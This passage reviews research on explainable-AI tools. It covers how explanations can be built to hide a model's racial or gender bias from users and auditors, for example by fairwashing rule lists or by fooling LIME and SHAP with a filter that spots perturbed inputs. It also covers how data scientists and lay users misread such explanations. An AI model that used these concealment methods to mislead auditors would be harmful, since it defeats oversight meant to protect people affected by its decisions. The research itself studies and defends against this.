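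Lakkaraju and Bastani explained this model by adapting MUSE, which searches for rules that imitate a black box. The outer conditions in a MUSE explanation divide the defendants into groups, and the inner ones give predictions within each group. MUSE draws on a pool of candidate conditions to find a set of rules that closely matches the black box's predictions, with few conditions and little overlap. Lakkaraju and Bastani removed every condition that mentioned a prohibited feature from the pool, and they gave extra credit for each desired feature that appeared in the rules. The search used only the model's outputs, not the model's own rules.

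One example is a 25-year-old Black man on a low wage who faces a felony charge. He has an active criminal status but no earlier felonies, convictions or missed court dates. He pays no rent, owns no house and has no children. The model predicts high risk because he is a Black man who pays no rent. The misleading explanation also predicts high risk, but because he faces a felony charge, has an active status and has no house or children. For a white man whose other details are the same, the model predicts low risk, while the explanation still predicts high risk. Comparing the two men would expose the model's use of race, but the model and the explanation disagree in fewer than 2% of cases, and the explanation doesn't show which cases those are.

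Lakkaraju and Bastani made three explanations with nearly equal fidelity, so that differences in trust would come from the features each one showed. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, along with its fidelity. The instructions included a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the main question was whether the student would trust the model "enough to deploy it".

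| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Shown | Not shown | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Not shown | Not shown | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with desired features only | Not shown | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

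Leaving race and gender out of the explanation greatly increased trust and lowered fidelity by less than two points. The students' written reasons were consistent with this, since they were mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

The groups were very small. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not report the sizes, but 9.1%, 10% and 70% fit groups of 11, 10 and 10. That leaves ten people for the last group, and no whole number out of ten gives 88%. One answer may be missing, since eight out of nine is close to 88% and fits the paper's claim that trust rose 9.8-fold. Even with groups this small, a gap as wide as one in 11 against seven in ten would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the further rise from 70% to 88% could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding prohibited features raises trust, but weak evidence that adding desired ones does.

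The model counts as untrustworthy by the participants' own standard, because only one of about 11 students who read its rules would deploy it. All of them had earlier taken a survey about which features a model should omit, which may have made them look for race and gender. The experiment also doesn't show which verdict was better. The rules that most students accepted and the rules that most rejected give the same prediction for 98 of 100 defendants. People who object to a model using race at all will think the explanation fooled the students. But the two sets of rules would have almost the same effects, so anyone who cares about how many Black defendants stay in jail should worry about both.

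The question was also hypothetical. No student decided a case or faced consequences for approving a model, so the answers measure stated trust rather than reliance. A court that buys a risk model may have months to examine it, with help from lawyers and auditors, but it may also care less than a law student about how the model uses race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani propose a remedy, which is to let users question the explanation system. A judge could ask how the model treats defendants of different races, and MUSE would return rules organised by race. They tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment, and one (16.7%) trusted the model. That is close to the 9.1% among students who read the model's rules, but with only six students the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. These students had also completed the feature survey, so they already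 had race and gender in mind. A user who doesn't suspect a problem may never ask the question that reveals it, and the remedy fails if a dishonest company controls the answers. Lakkaraju and Bastani also suggest explanations based on causes instead of correlations, but did not test them on people.

### Hiding bias from LIME, SHAP and auditors

Other researchers have studied how easily someone can hide a model's bias, using computation alone. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They imagine a company facing a complaint from a group of people who suspect discrimination. The company needs one set of rules that appears to explain all its decisions about them. The researchers' program, LaundryML, generates many rule lists and scores each on how closely it matches the company's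 model and how unequally it treats two groups, so the company can pick whichever list suits it.

The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the share of people who get a given prediction. On US census data, a model that predicted who earned over $50,000 a year had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The program LaundryML found a rule list that matched 90.8% of the model's predictions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On Florida data about reoffending, the model's gap between racial groups was 17 points and the rule list's was 8, but the rules matched only 74.8% of the model's predictions, low enough that an auditor might become suspicious. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. For every woman they studied whom the income model had rejected, the program found rules that also rejected her but treated men and women with similar records equally.

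Aïvodji and colleagues found that the laundered rules tended to match the black box slightly less well for people outside the complaining group. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested on four datasets whether an auditor could catch fairwashing by looking for this drop, and found that the method would not work reliably. Simple explanations with at most half the unfairness of the black box still had fidelity above 81% on the Florida data and above 90% on the others. Their fidelity was about as high for new people, and even for other black boxes trained on the same task. The researchers suggest calculating the range of unfairness among high-fidelity explanations of a model. A wide range would show that the company could easily choose an explanation that makes the model look fairer than it is.

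LIME and SHAP have a different weakness because they run a model on altered copies of real records, many of which don't resemble any real person, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) used this to hide a biased model behind a filter that sends real records to the biased model and altered copies to a harmless one that ignores race. Real defendants are still classified by race, but LIME and SHAP mostly explain the harmless model. The attack worked on three real datasets, though better against LIME than SHAP. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) proposes a way to detect models that behave abnormally on altered copies, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence, so an auditor who expects this attack has some protection.

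Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, took a trained neural network and trained it further, with a penalty whenever a small change in a chosen feature, such as gender, would affect its error. Accuracy changed little, but all six explanation methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, now ranked the feature low. In the census data, SHAP placed gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before the extra training and for almost none afterward. The extra training did not consistently increase or reduce the model's unfairness.

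The retrained network really had become less sensitive to small changes in gender, so no filter was deceiving the explanation methods here. The mistake is to treat a low importance score as evidence of fairness. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with five loan-style cases and a model that ignores age completely. Because of another feature, the model turns down the only young person who deserves a good outcome and accepts both older people who deserve one. Its importance score for age would still, correctly, be zero.

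Lakkaraju and Bastani provide evidence on whether people believe such explanations, for one set of rule summaries. The computational studies show that similar explanations can be built for many models, datasets and definitions of fairness, but not whether people would believe them.

### When the explainer and the user want different things

Most of these tricks require deliberate tampering, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that ordinary explanation methods leave so much to choice that a company can select a convenient answer without breaking any rule. They contrast cooperative settings with adversarial ones. When a company builds a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, both want the most helpful explanation. But a bank that refuses a loan to someone who suspects discrimination wants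 an explanation that the applicant can't contest. Legal debates about explanations mostly concern adversarial settings, whereas many technical papers assume cooperative ones.

Their central claim is that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. If LIME and SHAP give different reasons for a refused loan and both ran correctly, no further fact about the model would make one of them the true reason, because the two methods measure different things. Basic checks can rule out an explanation method that ignores the model, but many reasonable methods remain.

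Bordt and colleagues show that explanations can depend heavily on the choices made in producing them. When they ran four methods on one person's income prediction, SHAP gave the first feature a large role, while DiCE gave the ninth the most weight. In a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different statements for each person of the form "you would have got the loan if...". On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a patient about whom they agreed. SHAP explanations also depend on the reference group with which each person is compared. In a small artificial example, switching from one group to the whole population moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

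*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes how a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group without good reason might use this freedom. The bank could tell a refused applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that they would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. Both statements can be true of the model, so a check for false statements would find nothing wrong.

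To confirm that an explanation has anything to do with the model, an outside examiner must be able to run the model on cases of their own. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanation is then redundant. The examiner can test for discrimination directly, for example by comparing how often the model refuses qualified applicants from different groups. Access to the code and training data would reveal tampering with the explanation method, but it wouldn't identify one explanation as correct.

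This argument works better for a regulator than for the person refused a loan, who can't run the bank's model and has only the explanation. Bordt and colleagues would reply that an explanation nobody can check may be worse than none, because it can make an unjust decision look objective. They accept that explanations can build trust when two parties deal with each other for years, since a provider who lies risks being caught. A loan refusal, though, is usually a single exchange. A regulator could narrow the bank's choices by prescribing one method and one reference group, but the bank would still choose the model.

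They limit their criticism to post hoc explanations of single decisions in adversarial settings. They expect glass-box models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested these models in such settings.

### Explanations fitted to people's behaviour

Lakkaraju and Bastani had to ask people which features they wanted to see, whereas Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, learned from people's decisions what would sway them. Their four yes/no tasks were to judge whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. They first collected decisions from 272 people, who each judged 15 cases with an AI's prediction and a feature attribution. Some attributions came from LIME or SHAP, and others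 were altered versions. For each task, they then trained a small neural network on these decisions to predict what a person would decide. The networks were right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task.

For each case, the researchers then chose the answer they wanted people to give. A program started with random importance scores and adjusted them step by step until the network predicted that answer. The scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's actual prediction, so that the explanation would not openly contradict it. The program never examined the AI model, so the scores contained no information about how the AI had reached its prediction.

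In the harmful version, the desired answers depended on group membership. The program pushed people to judge that men earned over $50,000 and women did not, that Black defendants would reoffend and white ones would not, that Democratic-leaning texts were biased and Republican-leaning ones were not, and that texts were toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted Black people. In the helpful version, the desired answer came from a method that combines human judgements with the AI's prediction and generally does better than either. Li and Yin showed the harmful explanations to 310 new people and the helpful ones to 276, and compared both groups with 603 people who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations. Everyone doing the same task used the same AI.

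Li and Yin measured fairness by the gaps between groups in two kinds of mistake, false positives and false negatives. In the income task, a false positive means judging that someone makes over $50,000 when they don't.

| Task | AI's accuracy | Effect of harmful explanations | Effect of helpful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | Wider gap in false positives (p < 0.05) | Higher accuracy |
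| Reoffending | 62% | Wider gap in false positives (p < 0.05) | Higher accuracy |
| Biased text | 79% | Wider gap in false negatives (p < 0.01) | Higher accuracy |
| Toxic text | 86% | Possibly wider gap in false positives (p < 0.1) | No clear change |

The harmful explanations made decisions less fair in three tasks, but in each task the effect was clear on only one of the two measures. The analysis also adjusted for participants' trust in the AI, which they reported after seeing the explanations. The explanations could have changed that trust, so the adjustment may have distorted the estimates. The helpful explanations improved accuracy in the same three tasks, but designing them required better answers than the AI's, and anyone who had those answers could simply show them to people. The helpful explanations are therefore more convincing as evidence that explanations can steer people than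 as a way to design explanations.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. They inferred this from five-point ratings of qualities such as usefulness, transparency and fit with the participant's own reasoning, which mostly did not differ reliably between altered and ordinary explanations. This is weak evidence, because someone may find an explanation odd and still call it useful, and participants were not asked whether the explanations seemed altered. They also had no ordinary explanation of the same case for comparison. A simple technical check would have done little better at detecting the alterations. When Li and Yin measured how closely the importance scores tracked the AI's predictions, the harmful explanations scored lower than SHAP but about as well as LIME. The study tested only numerical scores, not the written reasons that language models can produce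 to deceive people.

The toxicity task was an exception, in that people who saw the harmful explanations trusted the AI less than people who saw LIME's (p < 0.01). They may also have found the explanations a worse fit with their own reasoning (p < 0.1). With ordinary explanations, people were right more than 80% of the time on this task, and readers can often see for themselves which words make a text toxic. Misleading scores are probably harder to spot when the task is to predict whether a stranger will reoffend, because few people know what the right scores would be.

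## Data scientists and lay users who misread explanation tools

People can also draw wrong conclusions from explanations that nobody designed to mislead them. Data scientists build and test models, so they should read SHAP scores and glass-box charts better than most people. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use such tools to find ordinary faults in a model and its data.

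### Six problems in an income model

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise for 11 data scientists. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants used a generalized additive model, whose charts show directly how much each value of a feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction. The other five used SHAP to explain a black-box model of about the same accuracy. Everyone received a printed tutorial, explored the data and charts freely, and answered ten questions, six of which concerned the problems.

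| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four crude groups | 3 of 11 |
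| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model after seeing 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Participants found 2.5 problems on average, according to the paper, although the counts in its table give 2.6. The marking was generous, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as finding a problem. Most of the successes came from the last two problems, and the question about 1994 data nearly gave the answer away. Participants found only 11 of a possible 44 instances of the other four problems, which were hidden in the data. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

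The altered ages show how people can find reasons to accept a flaw they have noticed. Analysts often fill in missing ages with the average. Here the researchers used the average, 38, only for high earners, so the models learned to predict high incomes for people of that age. The charts showed a spike at 38, which was a reason to inspect the data, since there is no obvious reason why people should earn far more at 38 than at 37 or 39. One participant with the glass-box model noticed the spike, admitted not knowing the cause, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another, who used SHAP, ran a statistical test on the data, found the same pattern, declared, "All's good!" and gave confidence ratings of 7 out of 7. But the test could not confirm that the pattern was real, because it used the same altered data as the model.

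The charts correctly showed that the model treated age 38 as special. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still not help a reader who doesn't recognise the fault it shows.

The researchers judged that two participants relied on their tools too little. One complained that the glass-box charts were only a visualization and offered no interpretation. The other lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer. This participant had also noticed that the charts used different scales. Many others missed this and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

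### Charts with the wrong feature names

Kaur and colleagues followed the exercise with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the ordinary charts. For the other half, the researchers kept the models unchanged but rearranged the feature names in the charts of overall importance and of individual predictions, so that the least important features appeared most important.

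With both tools, people who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable (p < 0.001). Kaur and colleagues found this reassuring because it means people respond to what a chart contains, not merely to having one. But the rearrangement did not detectably change how ready people thought the model was for deployment, or how many voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model's readiness above neutral, and only 18.3% rated it low.

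The result is mixed because the strange charts made people less confident without visibly changing what they would do, and doubt protects nobody if it doesn't affect the decision to deploy a model. People also seem to have doubted the wrong thing, since they rated the explanations the researchers had scrambled as just as reasonable as the ordinary ones. Those who saw ordinary charts had no good reason to be more confident, because their model had learned from the same faulty data.

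The lack of a difference in readiness to deploy is weaker evidence than the drop in confidence. With about 100 people on each side, the survey could have missed a modest effect. Few people in any group wrote down a suspicion, so the groups had little room to differ, and some people may have had doubts they did not mention.

Users of glass-box charts answered more questions about the charts correctly, felt more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort than SHAP users. They were also more sceptical of the model when the feature names were rearranged, which is the most useful advantage because it involves noticing that something is wrong. However, they were no less ready to deploy the model and no more likely to voice suspicions. The survey compared two software packages with different charts and different underlying models, so clearer drawing may explain part of the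 advantage.

People who use a glass-box model also don't have to check whether a post hoc explanation matches the model. Of the 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed in *Position* (2026), nine used only glass-box models.

Even people who read the charts correctly often did not understand what the charts showed. When the researchers asked participants what the axes stood for, only 5.6% accurately described the importance-score axis in the charts of individual predictions, and 1.9% did in each of the other two kinds. About half did not understand that axis at all, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or people's actual incomes. Many others just repeated the axis title. Someone can pick out the third most important feature from a ranked list without knowing what "important" means, so correct answers to such questions are weak evidence of understanding.

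### Why people accepted the charts

Several participants in the first study trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a good reason. Others liked the charts themselves. The participant who had accepted the spike at 38 called the glass-box tool very transparent, because nothing else they had used showed a model this way.

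In the survey, most people who rated the model ready for deployment relied on intuition from past work. One thought the performance figures looked good compared with others they had seen, and would deploy the model to find out whether it worked. Some would persuade a customer by asking the customer to trust their judgment.

Participants also made up reasons for what the charts showed. One person with ordinary SHAP charts thought the model was right to predict higher incomes for widowed people, since they are more likely to inherit. Another, who saw rearranged charts, decided it made "actual sense" for a white, married, college-educated person with a full-time job to have a high income. That is plausible, but the chart had mislabelled which of those facts mattered to the model. Most facts in a census record have some believable connection to income, so almost any ranking of them can seem plausible.

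The minority who resisted used the charts as the designers intended. One asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another refused to consider deployment without an overall test score. Making the charts interactive does not seem to be enough to get others to do the same. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added interactive elements in an experiment with practitioners and found that these elements did not help.

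### Lay users who overrate their understanding

Companies increasingly want to show explanations to people with no technical training. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether such people fall for the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil had found for zippers and other devices. Participants played private lenders on a loan website, where a black-box model predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven features. A table showed 16 applicants and used colours to represent the SHAP scores. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could also load more applicants, or invent one and see the predicted risk.

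A moderator supervised 40 people by video call, and another 107 took part online without supervision. The online group first spent up to five minutes studying predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the table, wrote an explanation of how the model worked, took an eight-question test and saw their results. In six questions, they placed an applicant's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and in the other two they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also knowing how they interact.

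| When people rated their understanding | Supervised (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Both groups had learned something, but far less than a rating above 4 suggests. The online group was more confident in its answers, although it did no better on the test and its guesses were further from the model's predictions.

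Chromik and colleagues conclude that people fell for the illusion, but the two groups lost confidence at different points. In the supervised group, ratings fell when people tried to explain the model, as they had in the original experiments. In the online group, writing an explanation made no significant difference, and ratings fell only when people saw how many questions they had got wrong. The online group's drop shows overconfidence, but any disappointing test result might have produced it. This group also spent less time writing (6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9), so many of them may not have tried hard enough to discover what they didn't know.

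SHAP explanations also account for only a small part of the online group's overconfidence. The group rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the explanations added 0.42. Since nobody took the test without explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's real understanding as much as they raised the ratings.

Six people in the supervised group thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest what they misunderstood. The same fact can count differently for two applicants, because features interact. One person concluded that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else, until a new batch of applicants included an exception. Participants also remembered rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, but missed that gender mattered too. They understood individual predictions but could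 not tell which ones were typical of the model.

Similar overconfidence appears in higher-stakes work. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 cases in which people worked with an AI and explanations based on Shapley values. The explanations consistently raised analysts' confidence without improving their performance. According to the study, standard technical evaluations may therefore favour explanations that encourage people to follow an AI uncritically.

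Despite such results, studies still often measure success by self-ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, tests whether text from a language model helps people with charts such as SHAP plots, and it measures perceived understanding and perceived trust.

Lay users who understand a chart can use it to notice a model's bias. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) had non-experts study biased models through five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP. The better people understood a model, the less they trusted it, largely because they had noticed the bias. This is a correlation, but it means that a tool that lowers trust may be working well. A company that judges tools by how much users trust the model could choose the one that explains the model's faults worst.

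### When explanation methods disagree

A careful data scientist might run a second explanation method to check the first. Of 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another. The interviewee would have trusted the model given the first explanation but not the second.

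Nearly all the interviewees thought that the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, so they looked at which features came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

feature agreement = |top *k* of *A* ∩ top *k* of *B*| ÷ *k*

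Rank agreement counts only shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Suppose one method ranks income, debt and age highest for a refused loan, and another ranks debt, income and savings highest. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67, but rank agreement is zero because neither shared feature holds the same position in both.

The researchers compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the Florida data about COMPAS scores, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. But on photographs divided into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP called KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features.

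Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, five pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on. Twelve of the 25 had also given interviews. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time. They said they chose a method because it had better theory behind it or was more recent (33% of cases), because its explanation fitted their intuition better (32%), or because LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

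A method's theory is a good reason to choose it if it fits the question being asked, but a recent publication date is not. People who choose by intuition favour explanations that look plausible, which can hide a fault. One participant remarked that Gradient × Input treated only age and race as important, which might be a sign of biased data. A colleague who discarded that explanation because it looked wrong would miss the warning. A developer who keeps trying methods until one gives a sensible answer may also unintentionally end up with the sort of convenient explanation that Bordt and colleagues feared a bank would choose on purpose.

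The paper reports that 86% of respondents either resolved disagreements in their own work with ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve them. This figure covers only the 14 respondents who had used explanation methods and said they had encountered disagreements. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. The researchers recruited partly through groups devoted to explainable machine learning, whose members may notice disagreements more than most data scientists do.

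Measuring quality does not settle the choice as easily as those two people hoped. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are now so many proposed metrics for comparing methods that users still don't know how to proceed. Krishna and colleagues favour first deciding what an explanation is for, then picking the method that best serves that purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare people the choice, but agreement between two methods does not prove that either is faithful.

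### Whether expertise helps

Kaur's survey offers some evidence that experience helps. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less ready to deploy the model. But experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in confidence in the model (r = −0.27), and the researchers had not planned this analysis. One person with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' looked at rearranged charts and saw no "red flags".

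*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. Participants explored data on *Titanic* passengers with SHAP charts of a model that predicted who survived, talked through their thinking, and answered ten multiple-choice questions. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, while their average confidence was nearly the same, at 5.95 and 6.1 out of 7. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance. The questions also mostly tested how well people had read the model's outputs and explanations, which favoured the novices, who studied every chart closely while experts skimmed. A test of finding hidden faults might have favoured the experts.

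The two groups made different mistakes. Novices treated SHAP as the truth about both the model and the data, and seldom checked it any other way. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and took a single prediction as confirmation. Another read the charts as showing the opposite. Women survived the sinking far more often, so the first novice had probably misread or misremembered the chart, and checking the raw data would have revealed the error.

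Experts started from their own hypotheses, wrote code to test them and used SHAP only as an occasional check. This kept them from taking charts at face value, but many stopped consulting the charts once they had formed an impression. Several noticed signs, which most novices might have missed, that the model had learned too much from a few unusual passengers. They blamed SHAP for these signs and used them as a reason to ignore it. Only two experts recognised that the fault lay in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to expose it.

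These findings come from people aged 21 to 30, so even the experts may have had only a few years of practice. The researchers separated the groups mainly by scores on an AI literacy test, and chose the cutoff partly to make the groups similar in size. They had discarded a first round of recruits because most of those interviewed knew less than their test scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. Naqvi and colleagues suggest pairing experts with novices, so that one group's doubts balance the other's willingness to explore, but everyone in their study worked alone.

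## Explanations that raise acceptance of wrong advice

Experiments have found that explanations often make people follow an AI more, without making them much better at noticing when it is wrong. Unlike data scientists, who mostly examine a model before anyone uses it, a doctor or loan officer has to decide case by case whether to take its advice, and designers hope that explanations will help them reject bad advice. These experiments were larger than Papenmeier's earlier one with offensive tweets, which hinted at the same problem but had few participants and very few mistakes for them to catch.

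### An AI no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies crediting explanations with improving people's decisions, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. When crowd workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for instance, they were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People can raise their score in such a study simply by agreeing with the AI more often, so the gain doesn't show that explanations helped anyone catch mistakes.

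Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases where the AI and an average person would be about equally accurate. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, and asked people whether each was mostly positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of each set. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. The third task was 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI got 65% of these right, and people in the pilot got 67%.

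Participants learned after each review whether they were right, so they could work out how accurate the AI was. They earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score nobody could reach by copying the AI.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. This made it harder for explanations to help further, because low confidence already warns people of a possible mistake. Some groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, LIME identified the words that counted most towards the recommended answer, and the screen highlighted them. No automatic method could explain the law questions well, so one of the researchers condensed explanations from a preparation book to at most two sentences and wrote a similar argument for each wrong answer. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

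On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, better than the AI's own 84%. Adding highlights for the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

For beer reviews and law questions, this lack of an overall effect hid two opposite effects. People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, but worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested only the overall scores for significance and described this split from the averages. The AI also got only eight reviews wrong in each set and seven law questions, so other reviews or questions might have given a different result.

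The result was different for book reviews. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of these mistakes and so learned to discount the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law questions. If this account is right, explanations are most likely to mislead people about cases they would also find hard alone.

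The researchers also tried a less one-sided explanation. When the AI's confidence was below its usual level, the screen highlighted evidence for both possible answers. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One reason is that the AI was right about 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest. People would have needed some way to pick out the seven mistakes, because becoming equally sceptical about all 25 would lead them to reject more right advice than wrong.

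Participants still liked this design when a person had chosen the evidence. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, although those who saw the evidence were no more accurate. Few people seem to have used explanations to look for errors. Among those who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers classified, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Some used the highlights to read faster.

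In their own law-test experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave one group these human-written explanations. That group followed right advice 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the AI's answer alone, and corrected wrong advice 36.2% of the time, compared with 27.5%. The explanations did not appear to make wrong advice harder to resist in this experiment, but with 20 people per group, the result is weak evidence against the larger study.

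### When people prefer the less useful explanation

Because real decisions are harder to test, researchers often ask people to predict an AI's output or say which explanations they like. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether these shortcuts give the same results as an experiment in which people make decisions.

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers with either a list of the main ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of plates it classed as similar. Each participant who saw explanations saw one kind for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest.

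In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would say. In another, 102 people judged the fat content. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's answer and 65 saw its answer with explanations.

| Task | Measure | Ingredient lists | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI | People who preferred this kind | 38% | 62% |
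| Judging the food | Correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Judging the food | Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Judging the food | People who preferred this kind | 63% | 37% |

The two kinds of explanation did equally well on prediction scores, but people caught far more of the AI's mistakes when it showed them similar plates of food than when it listed ingredients (p = 0.01). Most of the people who judged the food nevertheless preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have chosen the explanation that helped them catch fewer mistakes. The people who predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar plates.

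Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from effort. They argue that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it and trust the AI when they are judging the food. People who predicted the AI's answers found ingredient lists slightly more demanding than photos of similar plates, and the researchers suspect that people who judged the food avoided this work. They did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations, so this is a guess. Photos may also make some errors easier to see. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, for example, participants could compare the pictures.

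A smaller study supports the idea that attention matters. In it, 11 people judged the food while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention, so this common way of studying users can change what they do.

Explanations also seemed to improve decisions overall in this experiment. People judged 46% of plates correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's answer and 74% with explanations as well, slightly below the AI's own 75%. The gain from explanations is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the analysis treated more than 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results. Because all the experiments used only one topic and two kinds of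 explanation, they show that the shortcuts can fail but not how often.

Researchers who want to know whether an explanation improves decisions should therefore test it on decisions, not on predictions of the AI's output or on ratings. Given Bansal's experiment, they should also compare it with something as simple as a confidence figure. Prediction tests still make sense for people whose job is to anticipate the model's output, such as auditors.

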